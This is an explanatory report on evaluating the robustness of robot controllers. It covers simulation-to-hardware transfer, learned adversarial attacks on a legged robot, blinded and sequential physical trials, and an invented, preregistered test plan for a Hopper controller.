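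Other differences come from the design of the tests. The aircraft controller's lead is 54% over a classical controller but 15% over a learned controller that met similar disturbances in training. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what an adversary adds, though it may still be too high because of the unequal dose. In RobustRLlib, comparing each method with its own base algorithm instead of the average standard method reduces the lead by 42% for online methods that alter the learning rule and by 31% for those that alter the simulation. Easy tasks can also hide a real benefit. On the cart and pole, plain PPO was almost perfect under the smaller steady command errors, so the robust methods had little room to do better.

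The choice of attacker probably explains the largest differences. Glossop and colleagues used fixed disturbances, Chen and colleagues mostly did the same, and the aircraft's test adversary had trained against a different controller. None of these tests searched hard for each controller's worst case. In the earlier Walker2d results, CAR-PPO scored nearly 13 times as much as plain PPO under the worst of six attacks on the readings. Robustness training can therefore help greatly against strong attacks on the readings but only modestly when a motor weakens or a load gets heavier. For a developer who expects worn motors, the 6-point gain is more relevant than the Walker2d result.

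## Do results from simulation hold on physical machines?

Some results hold on physical machines. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an attack in simulation that also toppled the real four-legged robot, with errors of the same size. But in a pendulum competition the same year, two learned controllers with good simulated robustness scores almost never completed one of the tasks on the real machine. Physical tests are far smaller than simulated ones, so they usually check a few selected results and can't repeat the whole comparison.

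### What changes on hardware

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that tests on physical robots typically have only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each trial and large controllers compute their commands slowly. If controllers succeed about half the time, the earlier formula for the number of runs implies that 50 trials per controller will reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 28 percentage points. Most of the simulated differences in the previous section would be too small to detect reliably.

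The machine and its setup also change during the test. Motors warm up and wear, and no operator can put an object back in exactly the same place. Suppose wear lowers every controller's success rate steadily from 60% to 40% over 100 runs. A tester who runs the baseline 50 times and then the candidate 50 times will measure about 55% for the baseline and 45% for the candidate, even if the two are equally good.

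Safety limits how a tester can perturb a physical machine. Falsified readings, altered commands and added delay can be applied in software as precisely as in simulation, but pushes and collisions are harder to repeat and can break the robot. The server of CloudPendulum, a service that runs users' controllers on real pendulums, can instead add a brief torque, such as 0.1 newton-metres for 0.075 seconds, or drive the pendulum to a new position within its safety limits. It can delay the move until the pendulum has stayed near its target for a set time, so that every controller has settled first. With that delay, a controller that never settles is never disturbed, and the tester has to count the run as a failure.

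Even this careful set-up can add an unplanned perturbation. While the server moves the pendulum, the position and velocity readings are zero. A controller that acted on these zeros would face false readings as well as the move, so the documentation advises users to detect the zeros and hold the last command.

The last difference is that an attacker trained in a simulator also learns from the simulator's mistakes. If simulated feet slip too easily at a certain angle, the attacker will learn to steer them to that angle and cause falls that could never happen on a real floor. A strong search is more likely to find such errors than random tests are, because it looks for anything that causes failure.

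### Attacks on a walking robot

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent unrealistic attacks by limiting what the attacker could do. Their main target was a controller for the ANYmal robot that had served in a winning entry to the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground environments, and rarely failed in use. The attacker could change three things:

| Point of entry | Largest change |
|---|---|
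| Velocity commands from the user | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
| Reported orientation | 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons along each axis |

A force of 15 newtons is about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Each change could grow by at most a tenth of its limit per 0.02-second control step, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to reach full strength from zero. Shi and colleagues did not alter the joint sensor readings because those sensors have negligible errors. They altered the orientation reading because the robot's own estimate of its orientation is often wrong. Motion-capture cameras showed errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor.

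They trained the attacker with PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty.$$

The attacker loses a point for every step that the robot stays up. The auxiliary reward $r^{\text{aux}}$ gives the attacker credit for tilting the robot's body, shaking it and overloading the motors, which helps the attacker learn before it has caused any falls. In the last term, $\theta_i$ are the weights of the attacker's $i$-th layer. Keeping these weights small stops the attack from jumping between extremes, which real orientation errors don't do.

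Whether the attack succeeded depended on the attacker's training goal. An attacker trained only to minimise the controller's reward, as in SA-RL, failed to topple the robot. A robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, while a fallen one scores zero, so making the robot walk badly lowered the reward more than toppling it would have.

In simulation, the attacker couldn't topple the robot through any single point of entry, but it succeeded with every combination of two. A robot with a simpler controller, which used no cameras or other terrain sensing, went through four standard push tests without a fall in 1,000 trials, but fell every time against a learned attacker limited to the same maximum force. Attacks on readings and commands also toppled a simulated robot that used model predictive control instead of a learned controller.

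People were much worse attackers than the learned one. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the robot with joysticks while it ran the simpler controller. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds against them. A learned attacker limited to five changes a second, with no access to the joint readings, needed 1.4 seconds.

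On the real robot, Shi and colleagues attacked only the reported orientation and the commands, because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. They worked on flat ground and stopped each run before the robot hit the floor. In both simulation and reality, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees. They don't say how many times they ran the test, but the agreement at both error levels is good evidence that the failure was not an artifact of the simulator. The test is weak evidence of how often the failure would happen in use, because although errors near 3 degrees do occur, the attack needs a particular sequence of them together with particular commands.

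They then retrained the controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned attacker 5% of the time. A new attacker failed to topple the robot under the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new attack while an operator pushed it. It kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance with the original controller. Retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four simulated terrains, so the gain didn't come from walking more slowly.

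It is less clear how much of the gain came from the attacker, because the retrained controller had more training than the original, and Shi and colleagues did not give the original the same extra training with random disturbances. The failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness. They retrained their simpler controller against an attacker that could push it sideways in only one direction, and it still fell to a new attacker that could push from the other side.

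### Scores that didn't carry over

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) reports simulation and hardware scores for the same teams. Each team's controller had to swing a double pendulum upright and balance it. The simulated robustness score is the share of successful swing-ups under six kinds of disturbance, including noise, delay and wrong physical parameters. On hardware, each controller had ten attempts, during which the motors applied random pushes that it could not know in advance. The table covers the acrobot, the version driven at the elbow.

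| Controller | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Hardware score | Hardware successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 8 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 10 of 10 |

The controller with the worst simulated scores won, but some controllers had changed between simulation and hardware. MC-PILCO had been retrained on recordings from the real pendulum, and teams could make adjustments at the venue, which EvolSAC's team did not attend. The table therefore can't show that the simulated test ranked four fixed controllers wrongly, but it does show that a high simulated robustness score doesn't guarantee good performance on hardware. HistorySAC's developers had even used real recordings to correct their simulator's physical parameters.

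MC-PILCO's lead over AR-EAPO is also uncertain. If two equally reliable controllers had two failures between them in 20 runs, both failures would come from the same controller 47% of the time. On the pendubot, the version driven at the shoulder, AR-EAPO had the best simulated robustness and also won on hardware, by 0.65 to 0.64.

### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot commands, so a change of scene can disturb them as much as a change in physics. Chen and colleagues say that these models encounter a variety of objects, viewpoints, layouts and instructions in use. They cite, among other works, *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 analysis of the models' robustness by Fei and colleagues.

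In Chen and colleagues' own simulated test, described earlier, a model called π0.5 kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity and 33% under the heaviest blur. The score measures how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the robot completed the task, so a robot could fit the battery by a different path and score poorly, or follow the path closely and narrowly miss. The result is a good reason to include blur in a test, but it doesn't establish that images matter more than physics for such models in general, because it covers only one model and one task.

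The second of the four severity levels matches the delay and command noise in the physical robot's logs. The delay is 83 milliseconds, so at 60 commands a second each command arrives five steps late. Chen and colleagues give no measured value for blur, which makes the blur results harder to interpret. If ordinary camera motion produces blur at the third level, the steep loss would be a concern in daily operation. If it produces less blur than the first level, the heaviest blur would test conditions far outside normal use.

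Calibrating a perturbation this way requires a more accurate instrument than the one under test. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion capture. To measure delay, a tester can compare the time of each command with the time the motor responds. To measure blur, the tester can photograph the same scene with the robot moving and at rest. The log should include the typical error, the spread of errors and how fast they change. Two sensors can have the same largest error even if one drifts slowly and the other jumps at every reading, and an attacker limited only by the size of the error could imitate either.

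*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,699 paired comparisons on physical robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. It tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models without training them on the specific tasks. No system completed more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories. A perturbation test would reveal little about systems that already fail this often. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, however, π0.5 succeeded in 94% of trials on a two-armed robot, which would be a much better starting point for such a test.

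Even a physical result may not carry over to another machine. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the models' rankings after this training agreed across different robots and their tasks. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

### Blinded and randomised trials

Physical comparisons use so few runs that small biases can decide the result. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) used a protocol that removes several of these biases to compare robot controllers pretrained on hundreds of tasks with controllers trained on a single task. Both kinds learn by imitating demonstrations rather than maximising a reward, but the protocol works for any controller.

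The team divided the trials into bundles. In each bundle, every controller ran once from the same starting arrangement, in random order, so gradual wear or changing daylight affected them all about equally. To restore the arrangement, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched an image of the desired scene laid over it. The operator did not know which controller was running. After each run, the operator answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

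Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with 2.3% of the original verdicts on success and 6.3% of the answers to individual questions. Errors of that size hardly affect a 30-point lead, but they could matter for a lead of 2 or 3 points.

The Toyota team gave each controller 50 real runs per task and condition, and usually 200 simulated ones. After further training on each task, the pretrained controllers did better overall on tasks included in their pretraining, both in simulation and on hardware, under normal and altered conditions. In simulation, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 with altered lighting, textures and camera positions. On hardware, they were clearly better in 2 of 3 comparisons in normal conditions and in 2 of 5 with new objects or a different robot station. Their overall lead therefore held on real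 robots, but the hardware test was too small to show whether the lead grows under disturbance, and its disturbances differed from those in simulation.

After the physical trials, the team found that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data. Repeating the trials on hardware would have been too expensive, so the team measured the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment.

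Comparisons across many laboratories need a different design because scenes can't be matched between sites. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators chose their own tasks but had to compare two controllers at a time without knowing which was which. The project collected more than 600 such comparisons of seven controllers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the resulting ranking matched one from exhaustive testing more closely than a ranking from a conventional single-site test would.

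*RoboColosseum* uses the same paired design, with a new task for every comparison, so one controller may happen to get harder tasks than another. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by estimating an ability $\theta$ for each controller and a difficulty $\beta$ for each task, with

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A task was probably hard if both controllers failed and easy if both succeeded. An operator's difficulty rating gives a first estimate. A tester could treat perturbations as tasks in the same model and estimate each one's severity from the failures it causes.

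Blinding matters even more when runs are dangerous. In *RoboColosseum*'s trials on fixed tasks, operators could stop a run that threatened to damage something, and the stopped run counted as a failure with no progress. An operator who expects the baseline to fall may stop it sooner than the candidate. An automatic rule, such as stopping at a certain tilt, would apply equally to both.

### Stopping early

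Operators want to stop once the winner seems obvious, or to add runs if the result is close. Doing either invalidates an ordinary statistical test, which assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance. If a tester compares two equally good controllers and checks for significance at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, at least one check will show a significant difference about 14% of the time.

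A sequential test allows repeated checks and still keeps the error rate at 5%. The following simple version works with paired runs. Ignore the pairs in which both controllers succeed or both fail. Start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the baseline does. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses for the candidate, the score is

$$1.5^{w}\times0.5^{l}.$$

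If the controllers are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the tester can check it after every pair and declare the candidate better as soon as it reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins and one loss.

Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, searches for stopping rules that need fewer trials. The tester chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials. For every possible count of successes at every stage, STEP specifies whether to continue, declare the candidate better or declare the baseline better. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the result is inconclusive. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, which also reduces wear on a physical robot.

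Nguyen and colleagues save runs differently, by comparing the pairs of controllers that should reduce uncertainty the most. Their ranking reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400–500 comparisons, while choosing pairs uniformly took about 1,000. This helps when comparing many controllers, but not when comparing one candidate with one baseline.

### When a simulated failure should count

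If an attack makes the candidate fail in simulation and nobody has reproduced the failure on the real machine, the developer may object that the simulator is wrong, and sometimes it is. The Toyota team's controllers turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator ended every run after a fixed time, whereas the operators of the real robot let it finish. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the real robot's success rate fell to a similar level, so many of the simulated failures would probably have been successes with more time.

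Counting only failures reproduced on physical machines would exclude the most dangerous ones. Researchers won't crash a real F-16 to confirm the failures that Delecki and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues tested the real robot only on flat ground for safety, although in simulation their attacker learned to turn the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall. Part of a failure also doesn't depend on the simulator's physics. If a false reading makes the network command a violent turn of the wrong joint, the same network will give the same command on the real robot from the same inputs, although the simulator may be wrong about what happens next.

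A simulated failure should provisionally count as real if the perturbation stays within limits measured on the physical machine and the failure persists under reasonable changes to the simulator. The tester can shorten the simulator's time step, extend the time limit, vary friction and mass within their known uncertainty, and repeat the attack in a second physics simulator. A fall that disappears with a shorter time step is probably a numerical error. If the failure persists, the developer should have to show that the physical machine withstands the attack, starting with a weak version and gradually strengthening it. Until then, an unconfirmed failure that could injure someone is reason enough to delay putting the robot among people.

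A claim that one controller is more robust than another needs more care, because the simulator may exaggerate the weaknesses of one of them. If the tester checks only the candidate's failures on hardware and deletes those that don't recur, the candidate's score can only improve. The tester should draw a random sample of failures from both controllers and rerun them on hardware. Suppose each controller fails 100 times in simulation, and 8 of 10 sampled failures recur on hardware for the candidate but 4 of 10 for the baseline. The best estimates are then 80 real failures for the candidate and 40 for the baseline. The sample should also include attacks that the controllers survived in simulation, since some of these may cause failures on hardware.

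## What does a complete test plan look like?

Suppose a developer uses PPO to train a new controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, while an adversary disturbs the controller's sensor readings and motor commands. The developer claims that the controller withstands sensor and actuator faults better than a reward-trained one. The plan below would test that claim. The developer, the plan, the results and all numbers without a named source are invented.

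### The claim as a testable statement

The developer's sentence names no score, no rival and no size of improvement. A version that a test could prove wrong is:

> On Hopper, controllers trained with the new method score on average at least 300 points more than matched baseline controllers, both under the scheduled faults and under the strongest adaptive attack. With no faults, they score at most 150 points less.

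A healthy Hopper receives about 3 points per step, so a gain of 300 points means roughly 100 more steps, or 0.8 seconds of hopping. The developer and a likely buyer would have to agree beforehand that a smaller gain doesn't justify the effort of adversarial training.

Each method trains 16 controllers on the same 16 seeds, so the runs form pairs. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between candidate and baseline over the pairs, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, the 95% interval is

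$$\bar d\pm 2.13\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{16}}.$$

The candidate passes a robustness test if the whole interval lies above 300 and fails if the whole interval lies below 300. Otherwise the test is unsettled. The same rule applies to the score without faults, with −150 in place of 300. The claim holds if the candidate passes all three tests, and the claim fails if the candidate fails any of them. Otherwise the claim is unsettled.

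That last sentence matters because registered rules often have gaps. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) predicted that a learner with fixed exploration noise would keep a good solution to a small control problem, and defined three possible outcomes before launching any runs. Three of the five runs fit none of these outcomes. The prediction still failed because no run kept the good solution, but a closer result would have been open to dispute. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) avoided such gaps by defining failure and strong success exactly and counting everything else as partial success.

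The number of pairs follows from the rule. If the true lead were exactly 300, the interval would clear 300 only one time in 40, so the developer needs to expect a larger lead, say 600. With $s=400$, an 80% chance of passing one robustness test takes about

$$n\approx\frac{8\,s^2}{(600-300)^2}\approx 14$$

pairs, and a correction for the small sample brings that to 16. The chance of passing all three tests is lower.

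*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) shows what happens without this calculation. It compared storing a robot agent's experience in its network's weights with storing it in a searchable memory. The registered test required a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percentage points. With 100 episodes per version and success rates near 25%, a gain had to reach 14.2 points to be significant, so the test had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. The two versions succeeded in 26 and 25 episodes, and the interval for the difference ran from −11 to 13 points. Tu therefore withdrew the claim but couldn't call it false.

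### Attackers, schedules and matched quantities

Each attacker has its own specification card, and the table gives only the entries that differ. Every attacker's objective is to minimise average return. The limit of 0.075 applies to normalised readings, and the limit of 0.1 to commands that range from −1 to 1, after the simulator has clipped them.

| Attacker | What it changes | Limit | Known to the developer? | Attackers per controller |
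|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings and commands | 0.075 and 0.1 | Yes | 1 |
| Robust Sarsa | Readings | 0.075 | Yes | 40 |
| SA-RL, sensors | Readings | 0.075 | Yes | 40 |
| SA-RL, motors | Commands | 0.1 | Yes | 40 |
| SA-RL, both | Readings and commands | 0.075 and 0.1 | Yes | 40 |
| PA-AD | Readings | 0.075 | No | 40 |

The plan keeps all three versions of SA-RL. In theory, the version that changes both readings and commands makes the two narrower ones unnecessary, but it has more to learn.

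Most of the fixed schedules are adapted from the library by Chen and colleagues. Sensor errors are in units of each reading's normal standard deviation.

| Schedule | Size | Timing | Known to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Standard deviation of 0.1 | New errors at every step | Yes |
| Biased sensors | Up to 0.1 | Drawn at the reset, then held | Yes |
| Late readings | 8 to 16 milliseconds | New delay for every episode | No |
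| Fading motors | From full strength to 0.8 | Straight line over 1,000 steps | Yes |
| Offset commands | 0.05 added to every command | Constant | Yes |
| Surging motors | Between 0.8 and 1.2 of full strength | Sine wave; period of 130 to 900 steps and starting phase drawn for every episode | No |

The fixed-schedule score is the average return over all six schedules, weighted equally. The main baseline trains under random disturbances, because a controller trained without them would be too easy to beat.

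| Quantity | Candidate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | PPO with an adversary | PPO with random disturbances |
| Disturbances in training | Chosen by the adversary, up to the limits above | Always at the same limits, in random directions |
| Interface | 11 readings, 3 motor commands, no memory | Same |
| Network | Two layers of 64 or 256 units | Same choice |
| Training steps | 2 million, plus 2 million for the adversary | 2 million, with trial runs to 4 million to see whether it has levelled off |
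| Tuning | 30 settings, 3 seeds each | Same |
| Score that picks the settings | Average return with no faults and under the public schedules | Same |
| Code | The developer's program | Same program with the adversary off |

Holding the baseline's disturbances at the limit makes them about as large as the adversary's, whereas the two probably differed in size in the aircraft study. The developer also trains three plain PPO controllers, which the red team uses to check that its attacks work.

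### The order of events

1. Register the plan. The developer and the red team file the statement, the tables, the decision rule and the analysis code with an outside service that records the date. The red team files a hash of the attacker and schedules that it is keeping secret. From then on, nobody can choose a score or a schedule because it flatters one side.
2. Train and tune. After equal tuning, each method trains 17 controllers on new seeds, 16 for the comparison and one for a pilot. The developer keeps all of them, including any that never learn to hop.
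3. Freeze both sets of controllers. The developer hands over every file at the same time, and the red team registers their hashes. If the baseline stayed open for longer, the developer could settle on a weak version after seeing how the candidate did.
4. Check the equipment. An attack with a limit of zero must leave returns unchanged, and SA-RL must push plain PPO below 1,000 points. If either check fails, nobody looks at the other scores until the red team has found out why.
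5. Run the fixed schedules. They need about 19 million simulator steps, and the attacks need roughly 600 times as many. If the candidate fails here, the claim has failed and the red team can skip the attacks.
6. Run the adaptive attacks with equal effort, and use one batch of episodes to find the strongest attacker for each controller.
7. Score on fresh seeds. Each controller meets its strongest attacker again in episodes that played no part in tuning, training or choosing the attacker. Only these scores enter the decision rule.
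8. Publish the scores, the code, the secret files, the trained attackers and recordings of the failures, whichever side won.

Published results give a realistic threshold for checking the red team's attacks on plain PPO. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that plain PPO scored 3,081 on Hopper without an attack, 2,923 under random noise, 756 under Robust Sarsa and 79 under SA-RL. If a red team's SA-RL attack leaves plain PPO at 2,500, the attack is broken.

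Gözel's study had two checks of this kind. The whole batch would have been invalid unless one version of the learner failed in a known way and another succeeded. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* also ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls first. Here, the red team could run its script on two invented sets of scores, one with a 600-point lead and one with no lead. The same study kept separate ranges of random seeds for design, training and evaluation, which is the easiest way to guarantee that the seeds in step 7 are fresh.

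To apply equal effort in step 6, the red team needs attack settings suited to both kinds of controller. It takes the 776 settings that Andam and colleagues searched and tries each one once on both pilot controllers. For each attack, it keeps the 20 settings that did the most damage to the candidate's pilot and the 20 that did the most damage to the baseline's. It then runs all 40 against every controller in the comparison.

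### Three invented results

In all three cases the baseline averages 3,200 points without faults, 2,150 under the fixed schedules and 820 under the strongest attack. The table shows the candidate's lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Invented result | Clear win | Win that vanishes | Win with a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | −30 (−110 to 50) | −20 (−100 to 60) | −480 (−640 to −320) |
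| Fixed schedules | 640 (440 to 840) | 610 (410 to 810) | 540 (340 to 740) |
| Strongest attack | 630 (420 to 840) | 50 (−160 to 260) | 680 (470 to 890) |
| Verdict on the claim | Holds | Fails | Fails |

In the first case, every interval is on the passing side of its threshold, so the developer can say that the candidate withstands attack better than the baseline. The developer can hardly say that it withstands attack well, though, because its score still drops from 3,170 points to 1,450 under attack.

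The second candidate does almost as well as the first until the adaptive attacks. Its lead then shrinks to 50 points, and the claim fails outright because the whole interval lies below 300. A red team that stopped after step 5 would have reported a lead of 610. The developer may still publish a narrower claim, that the controller does better under these six schedules, because the plan registered that test separately. The narrower claim may be enough for a buyer who expects worn motors and cheap sensors but no deliberate attacks.

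The third candidate is more robust by both measures but loses 15% of its normal score. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often faults occur. If a fraction $p$ of episodes have faults like the scheduled ones, the candidate earns more on average when

$$540\,p>480\,(1-p),$$

which means faults in more than 47% of episodes. Few machines are in such bad shape. The developer could weaken the adversary, retrain and enter a new round, but can't rescue this result by raising the allowed loss to 500 points afterwards.

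Real methods have this tradeoff too. On Hopper, Andam and colleagues' RaC-Radial scored 628 points more than Radial under the worst of three attacks but 870 points less without an attack. By the same calculation, RaC-Radial would be the better choice only if the robot were attacked in more than 58% of its episodes.

A lead of 350 points under attack, with an interval from 140 to 560, would leave the claim unsettled. Training a few more pairs at that point would invalidate the interval. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of language models that detect conflicts between Chinese laws, fixed its number of training runs at 18 and ruled out any extension. The developer can register a second test with more pairs and new seeds, or could have registered a sequential test at the start.

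### What registration can and can't do

Registration comes from clinical trials. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it, researchers file a timestamped plan of their hypotheses, design and analysis before they begin, then report every departure from it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapted the practice to machine learning.

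Predictions of how far social media posts will spread show how much an unregistered choice can matter. A model that predicts whether a post will reach ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because hardly any posts do. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result. A controller's developer has the same freedom, with several sensible scores for "robustness" and dozens of perturbation schedules to choose from.

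The template from Hofman and colleagues has two stages, one before any training and one before the final test. Steps 1 and 3 above follow it. The second stage lets developers learn from tuning, for example that a certain learning rate never works, while keeping the final test fixed. Under the template, developers can't change the model after the final test.

A registered plan can still be a bad one. Tu's test was properly registered but underpowered, which a reviewer could have caught with a simple calculation. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* points out that people use "registration" to mean two different things, one with peer review of the plan and one without. Peer review is worth having for an adversarial test, preferably by someone who has broken controllers before, because a missing attack is hard to add fairly once the scores are known.

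A timestamp also can't show that nobody ran the test privately beforehand, or that the team didn't register five plans and publish one. Dates in a team's own code repository are even weaker evidence, because whoever makes a commit can set its date by hand, so step 1 uses an outside service. An honest repository record is still useful. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) committed decision rules to a repository before testing a learned model of a robot's motion, but committed one rule 2.9 hours after its runs had finished and stopped calling that rule pre-registered.

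Researchers can fix a test plan in advance and still follow up on surprises. In Tu's first round of tests, the largest effect came from a comparison that the plan had not listed as a main test. Adding a searchable memory to an unchanged controller raised its success rate from 15% to 49%. Tu labelled this result exploratory, then registered follow-up tests with other versions of the controller. The memory raised the success rates of three of them from 19–26% to 53–55%, as predicted. Tu also registered a prediction that the original model, without any extra training, would do worse than the trained controller when both had the memory. That prediction was wrong, as the two scored 48% and 49%.

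### When a bug turns up halfway

Suppose an engineer notices, after the fixed schedules have run, that the biased-sensor program draws a new error at every step instead of holding one for the whole episode. The errors mostly cancel out, so the test was much milder than planned. Before running anything else, the red team should register a note stating what is wrong, who has seen which scores and what the team will rerun. It should then repeat the schedule on all 32 controllers, including those that did well the first time. The team should use the corrected scores as the test's results, because they come from the disturbance the plan described, and put the old scores in an appendix.

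Tu handled a similar problem differently. The simulator reset the scene after 24 seconds but sent no signal to the program that ran the trials, so some long episodes continued with the target in a new place. Tu kept the original success rates as the main results and printed a second count beside them, which included only successes before the reset. The gain from adding memory was 34 points by the first count and 36 by the second, and no verdict changed. Keeping the original numbers is safer when a rerun is impossible or when the researchers already know how the correction would affect the results. Hopper is easy to rerun, so there is little reason to keep scores from the wrong test.

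A clerical error in the documents needs only a dated correction. For example, Tu's plan gave one measurement in centimetres when the true unit was 0.45 centimetres, and a short erratum corrected the unit.

If the candidate controller misreads one of its sensors, the bug is a fault in the product under test, and repairing it starts a new round. If a bug breaks the match between the candidate and the baseline, for example because the baseline trained with the wrong motor limits, the comparison is invalid and both methods have to train again on new seeds.

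People look harder for bugs when they dislike a result, so whoever decides whether a suspected bug is real should see the two sets of controllers only as A and B. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a strict version of this blinding for physical robots, in which operators run the controllers under anonymous labels, reshuffle the labels for every starting position and open the sealed key after the session. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) also recommends that different people train and evaluate the robot, since those who have worked with it closely know how to set it up so that it succeeds.

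The plan also needs a rule for runs that crash or fail to train. *TypedCSIP* restarted a run with the same seed, up to twice, if a hardware or memory error stopped it, and replaced a run whose training failed with one using a backup seed. The restart rule suits Hopper, but failed training runs should stay in the average. Replacing them would hide from a buyer that the method sometimes produces a controller that can't hop, which makes it less reliable.

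### What to cut first when compute is short

At the rates Andam and colleagues report, 40 attackers of each kind against 32 controllers would take about 3,200 CPU-hours, and the pilot would take another 900. This assumes that attacks on commands take as long as attacks on readings. Running their full search against every controller would take 44,000 CPU-hours.

A team that can't afford 4,100 CPU-hours should decide what to drop before it registers the plan. If it waits until some scores are in, the scores will influence the choice. A sensible order is:

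1. Anything outside the main comparison, such as a second robot, severity ladders or a full attack on plain PPO.
2. PA-AD, which takes 29% of the attack time and rarely found the lowest score in Andam and colleagues' tests. Robust Sarsa is cheaper and found it most often, so it can become the secret attacker instead.
3. Half of the 40 settings for each remaining attack, keeping equal numbers from the two pilots.
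4. Training pairs, from 16 down to 12 or at worst 8.

Training pairs are cut late because losing them widens every interval. With $s=400$, the margin on each side is 213 points for 16 pairs, 254 for 12 and 334 for 8. With 8 pairs, the candidate would need a measured lead of about 634 points to pass a test with a threshold of 300. Some of Singh's comparisons had only four independent recordings, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 8, so the result could only be tentative even when all four agreed.

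Whatever the budget, the plan should keep the matched baseline, equal effort against the controller and the baseline, at least one attack that the developer didn't know about, and fresh episodes for the final score. If there isn't enough computing time for any adaptive attacks, the team should register only the narrower claim about the fixed schedules, without using the word "attack".

Preventable failures waste more compute than a slightly oversized plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced a published world model with a budget of four training runs. Before each launch, a script copied the committed code into an empty directory and checked that every file the program needed was there. This catches the common problem of a program that runs only on its author's computer. The team also wrote down beforehand what it could and couldn't conclude from each possible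 outcome. The equivalent for Hopper is a complete rehearsal, from the first schedule to the printed verdict, with one pilot pair, two attackers and five episodes. It would take a few hours and would probably have caught the sensor bug.
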